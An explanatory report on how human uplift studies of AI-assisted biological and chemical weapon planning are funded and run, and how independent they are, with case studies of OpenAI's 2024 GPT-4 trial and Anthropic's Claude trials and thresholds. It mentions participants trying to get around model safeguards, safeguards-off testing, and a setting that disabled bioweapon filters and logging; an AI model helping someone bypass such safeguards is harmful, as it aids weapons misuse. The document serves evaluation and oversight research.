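# Who Pays for Studies of AI Misuse, and How Independent They Are

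## What uplift studies measure, who can pay for them, and what independence means

Developers, the companies that train and release AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities. Some tests measure what a model can do by itself, and others measure what a person can do with its help. The second kind matters because a chatbot that contains a lot of information about virology is dangerous mainly if it makes someone better at growing a virus. Uplift is how much access to an AI system improves a person's performance on a harmful or dual-use task (one with both peaceful and hostile uses). A human uplift study is an experiment that measures this by comparing people who have the system with people who do not. Developers use the results, along with other evidence, to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company has said it will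 add protections.

Organisations define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares their definitions. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, count any gain in human performance from AI. The UK government's AI Security Institute applies the term to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, rarely uses the term, and has used it for the change in performance from one model version to the next, a comparison that involves no human participants.

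### How the experiment works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the users they worry about, often novices, and randomly assign each person to one of two groups. The control group can use the internet, while the treatment group can use both the internet and the AI system. Everyone attempts the same task, such as writing a plan to produce a pathogen, breaking into a practice network or carrying out a laboratory procedure. Graders score the work, preferably without knowing who had the AI, and the researchers compare the groups. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ little in talent or diligence, so the researchers can attribute a gap in results to the AI.

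Even an honest comparison can be spun. In a hypothetical trial with 50 people in each group, one person (2%) completes the task with the internet alone, and three (6%) complete it with the AI. A report could accurately say that the AI tripled the success rate, or that it added four percentage points and 94% of the people who had it still failed. Because the starting rate is so low, the ratio sounds alarming and the difference in points sounds reassuring. Neither figure is much use without an estimate of how many people would try. A four-point increase means about 400 extra successes in 10,000 attempts, and probably none in five.

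The invented result is also very weak evidence. If the same four people would have succeeded with or without the AI, random assignment would still split them at least this unevenly about six times in ten. The researchers would have to report a null result, which means that they found no statistically significant difference, not that they found zero uplift. How informative a null result is depends on the study's statistical power, the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. By the standard formula, a study would need roughly 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 2% to 6% at the conventional 5% significance level. *Principles and Guidelines* calls for a stricter level, 0.5%, for novel causal claims, which raises the number to about 630.

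Real studies are usually much smaller. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 and discussed 16 studies with them, six of which dealt with biology. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Studies that award marks rather than pass or fail can manage with fewer people, so a sample of 110 may still be enough. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), one of the few public attempts to measure uplift in a working laboratory, lacked the statistical power to produce a significant result. It suggests that future studies should focus more on how AI helps people than on statistical significance.

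### What practitioners say goes wrong

Size is not the only trouble. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described threats to three kinds of validity.

Internal validity concerns whether the AI caused the measured difference. Anyone in an uplift study's control group can open a chatbot at home, whereas the control group in a drug trial cannot easily get the drug. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines now have AI built in, so even control participants who follow the rules may get some AI help. Participants who know each other may also swap tips. Models also change during a study, sometimes without notice. One interviewee, who was planning a cybersecurity experiment, saw the same model begin to refuse many more requests after an update.

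Construct validity concerns whether a study's task represents the misuse people fear. Researchers have to narrow a misuse scenario to one pathway to study it, so a finding of no uplift on that pathway does not rule out uplift on others. Measured uplift also depends on what the control group can use, which is basic internet search in some studies and human experts or other software in others.

External validity is whether a study's result holds for other people and at other times. Researchers can't recruit actual terrorists, so they use students or professionals, whose motives differ. Skill with AI also varies. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for a complete novice who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning.

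More of these faults lead a study to understate uplift than to overstate it. The measured gap between the groups shrinks if the control group cheats, if participants use the AI poorly, or if the model refuses to help. Some faults can have the opposite effect, since people may try harder because they expect the AI to help, and a plan that looks good on paper may fail in the laboratory. But on balance, a funder who hoped for a reassuring result would not need to tamper with the study, because a small budget and inexperienced participants might be enough to produce one.

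### Why the studies need money and permission

A question-and-answer benchmark is a fixed set of questions that software puts to a model and marks automatically, so anyone with access can run it on the next model for little more than the cost of computing. A human study has to start again with new participants. One interviewee complained that reviewers ask for results on another model as if the study were a benchmark that one could "just rerun". Another wanted to study lawyers but settled for law students because lawyers' time cost too much. Paskov and colleagues add that a rigorous study of a long task may take months or years, and the model it tested may be out of date by then. An industry body and philanthropies funded the Active Site trial, in which participants worked in a laboratory.

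The most informative studies need money and safeguards-off access, which is use of a model without the filters that make the public version refuse dangerous requests. With the filters on, a low score may only mean that the filters worked at the time of the test. That is useful to know, but a determined attacker may get around the filters or steal the model, and the risk then depends on the model's underlying ability. If a model runs only on the developer's own computers, only the developer can switch the filters off. But anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so evaluators can run and modify it without asking.

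### Five sources of money and what each payer might hope for

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations that assess AI are now funded mostly by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. Three other sources are an industry fund, governments and a compulsory fee. The payers behind all five sources have reasons to prefer one result over another. These motives do not prove that anyone has distorted a finding, but they give readers some idea of where to check for bias.

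A developer has a reason to hope for low uplift, since a low result lets it release a model without expensive protections. If it also picks the evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to produce that result. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that evaluators who compete for repeat business have an incentive to be lenient, a familiar weakness of issuer-pays arrangements, in which the party under assessment chooses and pays its assessor. A developer can also have reasons to want a high result. Customers may take it as a sign that the model is powerful, and if the company announces new protections at the same time, regulators may take it as a sign that the company is careful. A high result may also help the case for rules that burden competitors more, especially open-weight developers.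 So when a developer pays for a study that finds high uplift, the finding does not necessarily go against the developer's interests.

A pooled fund collects money from several payers and distributes it through a body that none of them controls alone. If the payers are rival developers, the success of any one member's product need not depend on a study's result, which weakens the motive to bias the study. The members still share an interest in the industry looking manageable, but they may welcome bad news that persuades governments to spend on biosecurity or to impose standards that the members already meet.

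Philanthropic funders are usually suspected of favouring alarming results. People who fund AI safety tend to believe already that the danger is serious, and a finding of high uplift vindicates their past grants. But they also have to choose among risks, and a solid null result would let them spend money on something else. Some may even want a null result as proof that earlier safety work succeeded. Paskov and colleagues argue that public and philanthropic funders are well placed to pay for work that no single organisation has an incentive to do. The argument is plausible but not disinterested, because the RAND centre behind the study is partly funded by philanthropic gifts and grants. The centre states that donors have no influence over its findings.

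Governments have motives both to overstate and to understate the risk. A security agency can use evidence of a threat to defend its budget, while a ministry courting AI investment would prefer evidence that the products are safe. Officials can also keep results secret on security grounds. Brundage and colleagues found public reporting on government-led assessments uncommon and limited, with the UK institute a partial exception.

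Under a compulsory fee, the law makes developers pay and somebody else chooses the evaluator. Developers keep their old motives but can no longer act on them by choosing who evaluates them. The fee can also create a new motive, since an evaluator whose income depends on a danger has some reason to keep finding it. Kalkar and colleagues, who favour a compulsory fund, would forbid both pay that depends on a favourable result and extra pay for finding more failures. They work in AI evaluation, so they have a stake in the matter. Brundage and colleagues, who also consider insurers as payers, think the evidence on alternative payment models is too limited to recommend any of them yet.

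### What independence consists of

People commonly classify evaluations by the evaluator's ties to the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, distinguishes first-party evaluation by the developer, second-party evaluation by a contractor the developer hires, and third-party evaluation by people with no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. The report gives three reasons for valuing third parties. Thousands of people are willing to take part, far more than any company could employ. They come from a wider range of places and disciplines than a company's own staff, so they notice problems the staff would miss. Society also needs frank risk assessments from people who do not depend on the developer.

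Only the last of these reasons carries over well to uplift studies. Thousands of volunteers can probe a public chatbot, but they cannot all be given a version without safeguards, and few of them can run a laboratory trial. Bommasani and colleagues note that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, and that over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for legal protection for independent evaluators. A serious misuse study of a closed model therefore needs the developer's cooperation, even when no money changes hands, so a study labeled "third-party" can still depend heavily on the developer.

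*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers a more useful definition. Evaluators are independent when they can use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the resources. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue their work over time. Kalkar and colleagues observe that developers now largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. Breaking that control into its parts gives six questions a reader can ask about any uplift study.

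1. Who chose the question? A study of what novices can do with a model today answers a different question from what they could do after years of practice with it. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people often conflate the two, although the second is often the one that matters for safety.

2. Who paid? Payment includes free use of models and computing credits. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as being in the evaluator's hands for as long as it lasts, because the funder cannot take it back at will. They treat a provider's credits as only partly so. Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know whether the developer pays an outside tester.

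3. Who gave access? An evaluator who takes no fee may still need the next model. Brundage and colleagues describe an implicit pressure on assessors to avoid findings or disclosures that could jeopardise future access.

4. Who controlled the design? Taking part is not the same as control. In a 2025 joint exercise among government institutes, which Adan and colleagues examined, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the work, and no document shows Kenya running a model. Control of the design is not enough either. In the 12 African evaluation projects that they studied, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the money, computing and model access never achieved more than partial independence.

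5. Who could block publication? Publication rights are the terms that say what an evaluator may publish, and who may delay, redact or stop it. Some control is reasonable, since a biological study needs an information hazard review, a check for content that could help someone cause harm. The difficulty is that outsiders cannot easily tell a dangerous detail from an embarrassing one after somebody has removed it. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, the researchers did not expect to publish three, for proprietary or security reasons. A contract can guarantee the right to publish, but whether a researcher can get such a contract depends on bargaining power.

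6. Who decided what the result meant? A rise from 2% to 6% does not come with a verdict attached. Somebody has to say whether it crosses a capability threshold, and if the developer wrote the threshold and also reads the result, an outside team may have run a flawless trial without having any say in the decision that the trial was meant to inform.

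## OpenAI's 2024 study of its own model and biological threats

On 31 January 2024 OpenAI published what it believed was the largest human study so far of whether AI gives people better access to information about biological weapons. The company designed the study, paid for it, supplied the model and interpreted the results, with a contractor's help on the biology. The model is now obsolete, so the finding has little bearing on what AI can do today. But OpenAI published enough about the study for outsiders to dispute its interpretation, and the dispute shows how much a conclusion can depend on a developer's own choices.

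### The experiment

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 participants. Fifty were biology experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people from each cohort to use only the internet, and the other 25 to use the internet and GPT-4, which was then the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT.

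Every participant attempted five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Nobody handled any biological material. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and the marking rubrics. Each task concerned a different agent, so that nobody could combine the answers to make one weapon. Participants worked in supervised sessions of up to five hours, and OpenAI told the control groups that any use of generative AI would disqualify them.

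A Gryphon expert with a doctorate in virology scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing whether its author had used GPT-4. A second expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI checked them again with an automated grader. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard the participants found it, for a total of five outcome measures.

Students and experts used different versions of GPT-4. Students had the standard version, gpt-4-0613, with its safeguards on. Experts had a research-only version that answered dangerous questions directly, and they used it at a secure site where staff had taken their phones. These precautions were sensible, but they make the two groups harder to compare. If experts gained more than students, the reason could be that expertise helps people use the model or that the experts' version didn't refuse. OpenAI noticed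 that students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards.

Experts gained more from GPT-4 than students did, scoring on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, compared with a gain of 0.25 points for students. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, though OpenAI warned that these might partly reflect the length of chatbot answers, since people searching the web don't write down every detail they find. GPT-4 did not make either group noticeably faster, and innovation scores were low with or without it. None of the differences was statistically significant by OpenAI's test, and the company said that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

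### The dispute over the statistics

Researchers who run many tests should expect some to come out significant by luck. At the usual 5% level, ten independent tests of a product that has no effect have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive, and fifty have a 92% chance. OpenAI ran a t-test, a standard way of comparing two averages, for every measure, task and cohort. It then applied the Bonferroni correction, which reduces the risk of false positives by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Five measures, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 tests, so correcting for all of them would lower the threshold for each to 0.1%. If OpenAI instead corrected within each measure, the threshold for each of the ten accuracy tests would be 0.5%.

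The correction reduces statistical power. Suppose GPT-4 raised scores by half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), which is conventionally considered a medium-sized effect. With 25 people in each group, a single uncorrected test would detect it about 54% of the time. At the 0.5% threshold the chance falls to about 19%, and at 0.1% to about 8%. So on any one task, OpenAI was likely to find no statistically significant effect even if GPT-4 helped this much. The company acknowledged that its sample could reveal only very large effects.

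OpenAI also disclosed in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy, because it would not have had to correct for multiple comparisons.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, based his criticism on that footnote. He argued that the Bonferroni correction is meant for scientists who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one works. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that access to the model makes people more accurate. That hypothesis needs only one test, and by OpenAI's own account the result of that test was significant. Marcus guessed that the mistake was not deliberate, but it meant that OpenAI underreported a risk from its own product.

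He is right about the main point, that correcting for 50 tests makes very little sense if the question is whether GPT-4 helps at all, though it does make sense if the question is which particular tasks it helps with.

OpenAI's text gives the average gains without confidence intervals, but the footnote also allows a rough estimate of the uncertainty. If the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points, and OpenAI used the same one-sided test as elsewhere, which looks only for improvement, then for the result to be significant at 5%, the gain must be at least 0.47 standard deviations and the 95% confidence interval can be no wider than about −0.2 to 1.9 points. An interval that wide would be consistent with the model giving experts no help or adding nearly two points out of ten.

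The phrase "at most a mild uplift" is therefore too strong, because a null result from a small study cannot set an upper limit on the effect. OpenAI did have other reasons for playing the result down. Its staff had found that dangerous protocols were already easy to find online, and the study did not test whether anyone could carry one out in a laboratory. These points suggest that a gain in information matters less, but they don't show that the gain was small. OpenAI also admitted that nobody knew what size of gain would be dangerous, so it is hard to say what "mild" meant.

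In the same paper's discussion section, OpenAI gives a more worried interpretation of the results, that the unfiltered model may increase experts' ability to get information about biological threats. The version that spread was more reassuring. Marcus quotes a Bloomberg report that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk. In March, Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this study and a RAND study published the same month as OpenAI's had both found that a chatbot gave people no advantage in planning misuse, although he warned readers not to treat either as conclusive.

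Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. OpenAI counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, as a rough marker of concern, and among experts the GPT-4 group did better on all five tasks. Marcus compared this to flipping five coins and getting five tails, a 1-in-32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain a few stronger biologists, all five comparisons would shift in its favor.

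Marcus also pointed out that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the mark on the formulation task, against one of 25 without it, and called this a fourfold increase in the chance of success. The observed success rate was four times as high, but if the same five people would have succeeded with or without GPT-4, random assignment would still put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. Marcus picked this task after seeing the results, and the Bonferroni correction is meant to guard against false positives from that kind of selection.

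Marcus's reading still seems closer to the truth than the headline. Unfiltered GPT-4 probably helped experts somewhat on written tasks, but the study could not determine by how much. Marcus added that even a tiny effect could matter enormously if it enabled one malicious expert to succeed. That is true of almost any biological risk, though, and it does not make the estimate more certain.

### What registration would have settled

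OpenAI had to decide whether to average the five tasks or test each one separately, whether to treat accuracy as the main outcome or all five measures as equally important, and whether to analyse experts alone or together with students. It also chose a cut-off of 8 out of 10, which Marcus called arbitrary. But OpenAI reported similar results with a cut-off of 7 and said that very few people scored 9 or 10 on most tasks.

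Researchers can preregister a study by depositing a dated plan of the analysis before they see any data, which keeps them from choosing the analysis afterward. OpenAI's paper mentions no such plan. If the company had named total accuracy among experts as its one primary test, it would have had no reason to apply the correction and would have had to report a significant uplift. Marcus wanted a follow-up that did this with a larger group of experts.

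Preregistration would also have constrained the critics. Marcus called accuracy the obvious hypothesis only after the accuracy results were out. If GPT-4 users had only finished faster, someone could have called speed the obvious hypothesis, since an attacker presumably cares about time too. Even a test of total accuracy involves two cohorts, and correcting for both would lower the significance threshold to 2.5%. The footnote does not give enough information to tell whether the result would have met that threshold.

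A registered plan would not have provided 100 people instead of 25, or given the students an unfiltered model. More money would not have entirely fixed the sample size either, because OpenAI kept the number down partly to avoid teaching more people about biological weapons.

Oddly, OpenAI led with the conventional statistical result even though it had recognized the problem with it. It wrote that conventional methods guard against false alarms, whereas in this field a missed danger could do far more harm, and it stressed this limitation in its appendix. Bad faith is an unlikely explanation, because a company trying to bury bad news would probably not have disclosed the limitation. It seems more likely that nobody involved had a strong reason to push for the more alarming summary, as an outside author might have.

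### How independent the study was, and the case for doing it in-house

For this study, the answer to most of the six questions about independence is OpenAI. The company paid for it and chose to examine access to information about known threats rather than help in inventing new ones. It also controlled access to the model, decided what to publish, and interpreted the result.

The design was the only part of the study that OpenAI did not fully control. Gryphon wrote the tasks and rubrics, graded the answers, trained the participants and ran the ethics review. Because outsiders graded the answers blind, OpenAI could not easily have influenced individual scores. Nobody in the dispute questioned those scores, only what OpenAI did with them afterwards, and blind grading offers no protection at that stage. Readers also could not get another account from the participants, who had all signed non-disclosure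 agreements.

There is still a decent case for in-house studies, because an in-house team already has access to the model without its safeguards and can start without negotiating a contract. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), most of the Preparedness Framework, the policy OpenAI uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, dates to December 2023. The biological study appeared within weeks of it. That speed did not help much, because the public had already been using GPT-4 for months, so the result came too late to inform its release.

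The best argument for the study is that OpenAI published a method other groups could copy, including the two cohorts, the internet-only baseline, the blind grading and the security arrangements. Those groups could not repeat the test, because OpenAI withheld the tasks and rubrics as information hazards. That was probably the right decision, but it meant that only OpenAI and its contractor could rerun the experiment and settle the dispute.

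### What OpenAI promises about outside testing

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes outside testing conditional. Every covered model goes through automated tests. Laboratory studies and outside evaluations belong to a second tier of "deep dives", which the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, can recommend if it wants more evidence. If OpenAI decides a release warrants deeper testing, it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". It makes a similar promise about outside tests of its safeguards, provided high-quality testing is available. The committee may also ask independent experts for an opinion. Senior management can reject the committee's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The section on outside participation contains no terms on who pays evaluators or what they may publish.

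OpenAI is therefore not required to repeat the 2024 study, and the old design would not quite fit the policy. The framework's "High" threshold for biology concerns meaningful help to novices, defined as people with a basic technical background, in creating known threats. In 2024 the participants closest to that description were the students, whose version of the model had its safeguards on.

OpenAI has done more than it promised. In an account of its external testing, it reports that it has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since the launch of GPT-4, and that it arranged outside assessments of several risks for GPT-5, including whether the model could plan laboratory work. It describes these as a supplement to the evaluations under the framework.

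*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the promises of 12 developers against 65 criteria. One criterion was third-party replication of evaluations, which would have been the natural way to resolve the argument over the 2024 study. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, scored 50% on it and OpenAI scored 25%. Those were the two highest scores, and both companies had left outside involvement to their own discretion. All 12 developers scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

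The percentages need some caution. Stelling and colleagues did the work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, and took their ideal from an earlier paper led by one of the co-authors. They scored written commitments rather than conduct, and acknowledged that the scoring was partly subjective. A different team might well have given OpenAI 40% for replication. The zero is harder to dispute, because the framework contains no such commitment.

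The terms may soon change. In August 2026, a month after dissolving the preparedness team responsible for the framework, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework and would involve outside organisations, The Next Web reported. It has since signed agreements with four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In September it also published principles for outside assessors, which include time for the company to fix problems before findings are published, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A short delay is normal when a tester has found a weakness that attackers could use. For an uplift result, the company may have nothing to fix except the wording, so it matters how long the delay can last and whether the assessor can publish once it ends.

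## Anthropic's weapons-uplift trials and the contractors developers hire

Anthropic's trials are smaller than OpenAI's 2024 study, but Anthropic has repeated them as its models have improved, and it uses the results to help decide which protections a model needs. In *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025), the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compared seven developers and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. The comparison does not count OpenAI's earlier study.

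### How a result becomes a requirement

Anthropic wrote its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets capability thresholds and matches them with protections. In 2025 it graded these protections by AI Safety Level. A model needed the third level, ASL-3, if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. ASL-3 covers security against theft of the model and safeguards on its use. Anthropic says the safeguards must withstand persistent attempts at misuse, though it found it hard to set a precise target.

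Most of Anthropic's tests aim to show that a model is safely below a threshold. If a model does too well on them, the company may add the protections as a precaution, even without proof that the model has crossed the threshold. An Anthropic official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final decision.

### The trial of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published with the model in May 2025, describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other participants also had either Opus 4 or the less capable Sonnet 4, with safeguards removed. Two outside companies, SepalAI and Mercor, supplied the participants. Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

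The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic divides the assisted score by the control score to get an uplift ratio, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. All participants, with or without Claude, made critical mistakes.

Anthropic judged that an uplift ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, while a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, within the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided this was too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3 capabilities and released the model with ASL-3 protections. It released Sonnet 4 with a lower level of protection.

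The trial is good evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but it was too small to show whether the true ratio was above or below 2.8. The Opus 4 group scored 63%, and a score of 70% would have raised the ratio to 2.8. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points on either side for both that group and the control group. If those margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.7 to 4.

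Other tests gave mixed results. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model over three days and found substantially higher risk in some parts of the process. Opus 4 also attempted two long virology tasks without human help. It scored 0.83 on one, above the 0.80 mark that would count as evidence of crossing the threshold, and 0.72 on the other, which called for further evaluation. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Anthropic gave no formula for combining these results, and its staff weighed them and chose the more cautious answer.

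Anthropic adopted protections that its uplift result did not require, which is a point in favour of developers running their own trials. But a high result can also benefit a developer, so the decision was not purely a sacrifice.

### Epoch AI's criticism

Ho and Berg (2025), two researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, criticised these evaluations in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They examined what eight developers had published about biological risk and could not tell where the marks of 5 and 2.8 came from. The control group scored 25%, so a fivefold uplift would require a score of 125%, and Anthropic had not said whether scores could exceed 100%.

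If scores could not exceed 100%, the highest possible ratio was 4, and no result could have reached the threshold for significant risk. Anthropic also gave a second threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to reach, because the control group's score of 25% left room for a gain of only 75 points.

Ho and Berg accepted that developers have to keep some details secret, but knowing the range of a score does not help anyone build a weapon. They concluded that readers could do little more than take developers' claims on trust. Anthropic was one of the more open companies, reporting ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for its o3 and o4-mini models. Ho and Berg found no published information from four of the eight developers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) likewise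 named the Claude 4 report as one of three whose documentation was among the most detailed.

Anthropic had given a partial answer in the Opus 4 card. It said that some thresholds and results were too sensitive to publish, but that it shared the complete assessment with its external red-teaming partners (outside experts who try to draw dangerous help out of a model) and with partners who test models before release. That is a reasonable way to handle dangerous details, but it doesn't explain why the range of the score is missing or help readers who are not partners.

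Despite this, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3. Their position is consistent, because weak evidence can be enough to show that a danger can't be ruled out. The same evidence would be a much worse basis for concluding that a model had stayed below a threshold. Anthropic reached that conclusion about a far more capable model in June 2026.

### New thresholds and the 2026 trials

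By then Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain a known weapon and use it, with the potential for catastrophic damage. A model meets CB-2 if it can stand in for the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons, so that a well-resourced team would no longer need to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

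Anthropic now treats its most capable models as CB-1 by default, so the open question is whether they reach CB-2. It has increasingly tested people with doctorates instead of novices. In November 2025 it reported that participants with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a virus-reconstruction task when they used Claude Opus 4.5. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that average scores in a virology trial ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the highest-scoring setup with that model. Participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used the older Claude Opus 4.6.

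These ratios can't be read as a trend. Both the participants and the task changed between May 2025, when the ratio was 2.53, and November, when it was 1.97, so the drop doesn't show that Claude became less dangerous. People with doctorates can do more without help, which leaves less room for a large ratio.

The June 2026 card covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 is the public version with safeguards, while Mythos 5 is for vetted users and has fewer restrictions. Anthropic described three exercises with human participants.

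In the biological trial, five teams of three developed scenarios for a catastrophic attack. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, an operations expert and someone skilled in using language models. The card describes no comparison group without the model, so this "uplift trial" was not a controlled experiment. The teams themselves reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the most help in delivering and spreading an agent and the least in acquiring and producing it. Reviewers tested the plans and found critical gaps in every one.

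In a chemical trial, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and a control group of three worked with only the internet. Anthropic reported "significant uplift" over the control group but gave no scores or statistical test, so "significant" may only mean large. A trial this small would reliably detect only differences of at least about 2.2 standard deviations, more than four times a medium-sized effect.

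In the exercise that Anthropic found most worrying, six biologists with doctorates, each paired with a language-model expert, had 16 hours to design a defence for crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, two of them world-leading, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that producing the plans without AI would have taken 40 to 95 working days.

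Anthropic suggested that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but all six teams had the model, so the trial did not measure the advantage without it. Graders also had to use their judgement to estimate the working days, since no team did the work unaided. If all six teams had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five.

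Anthropic gave ratings such as "moderate" for these exercises instead of uplift ratios, and it did not name the class of agent that all five biological teams chose. Withholding the agent makes sense, but leaving out the chemists' scores is harder to justify, because the company had published comparable averages in 2025 without naming an agent.

### Why Anthropic decided that CB-2 was not crossed

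Anthropic believed that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts working on a new biological weapon and materially improve their chances, but judged that the model had not met the CB-2 threshold. CB-2 requires a model to replace scarce experts, so a model that halved a team's working time would still fall below the threshold if the team needed a world-class virologist.

The case that the model had crossed the threshold rested on the crop exercise, expert testers' accounts, and a computer test in which the model predicted which altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble. Several testers reported that the model had done work they would otherwise have hired a specialist to do. The main weaknesses Anthropic cited against crossing were that the model rarely produced ideas reviewers considered new, though it recombined published knowledge well, and that it showed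 poor strategic judgement, sometimes carrying out plans after noticing flaws in them. Anthropic added that models tend to do worse in real settings than in tests, and that getting the best out of them still takes a lot of expertise.

No measurement settled whether Mythos 5 had crossed the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic had no score at which poor judgement becomes disqualifying, and it could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. It called the decision much less clear than for earlier models and placed Mythos 5 near the threshold. In 2025, Anthropic treated Opus 4 as if it had crossed the ASL-3 threshold because it could not rule that out. It still applies that caution to CB-1, but for CB-2 it relied on its best guess that Mythos 5 fell short.

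A reasonable defence of this is that the company took precautions despite the verdict. It added filters to Fable 5 that block advanced biological research and planned a programme to give vetted researchers access. It also said that the risk from new weapons was low but higher than for any previous model, and that a determined state might have a significant chance of getting access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing it.

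The weak point is the wording of the threshold. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace most forms of world-class expertise, but thought that it might now do so in a few areas. If a particular weapon requires expertise in only one of those areas, the model may already have removed the barrier that CB-2 describes. Whether replacing experts in a few areas should be enough to cross the threshold depends on how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic made that judgment, and it had also written the threshold and run most of the tests.

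Outside reviewers used public evidence to check the reasoning for the next model, Claude Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed that the model probably fell below CB-2, but objected that the finding depended heavily on subjective judgements from perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability, because they estimated that the human participants had received two to ten times as many resources as the model. They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk before release, although it had given third parties a version of the model to test for other dangers.

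### SecureBio's reviews

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has begun to provide some of that outside assessment. It published a pilot review of the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's work, based on an earlier risk report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models together. *Review of the CB risk determination* cites the pilot for the idea that an assessor could draw public conclusions if it saw all the non-public data behind a decision and got answers to follow-up questions. SecureBio has since begun reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Reuters reported on 15 October that this review was still under way.

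The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's August disclosure that a setting meant for internal use had disabled both the filters and the records that would have revealed the problem. Anthropic later had a Claude model search the conversations for harmful biological content, and it marked 1,197 as high risk, including 757 from the company's own teams. Anthropic also wrote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. Hiring people to test a dangerous model is therefore a risk in itself, and the public learned of this case because Anthropic chose to include it in its own report.

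Reviewers of a chapter can check whether Anthropic's conclusions follow from its evidence, but their review can't make up for a trial with three people in the control group.

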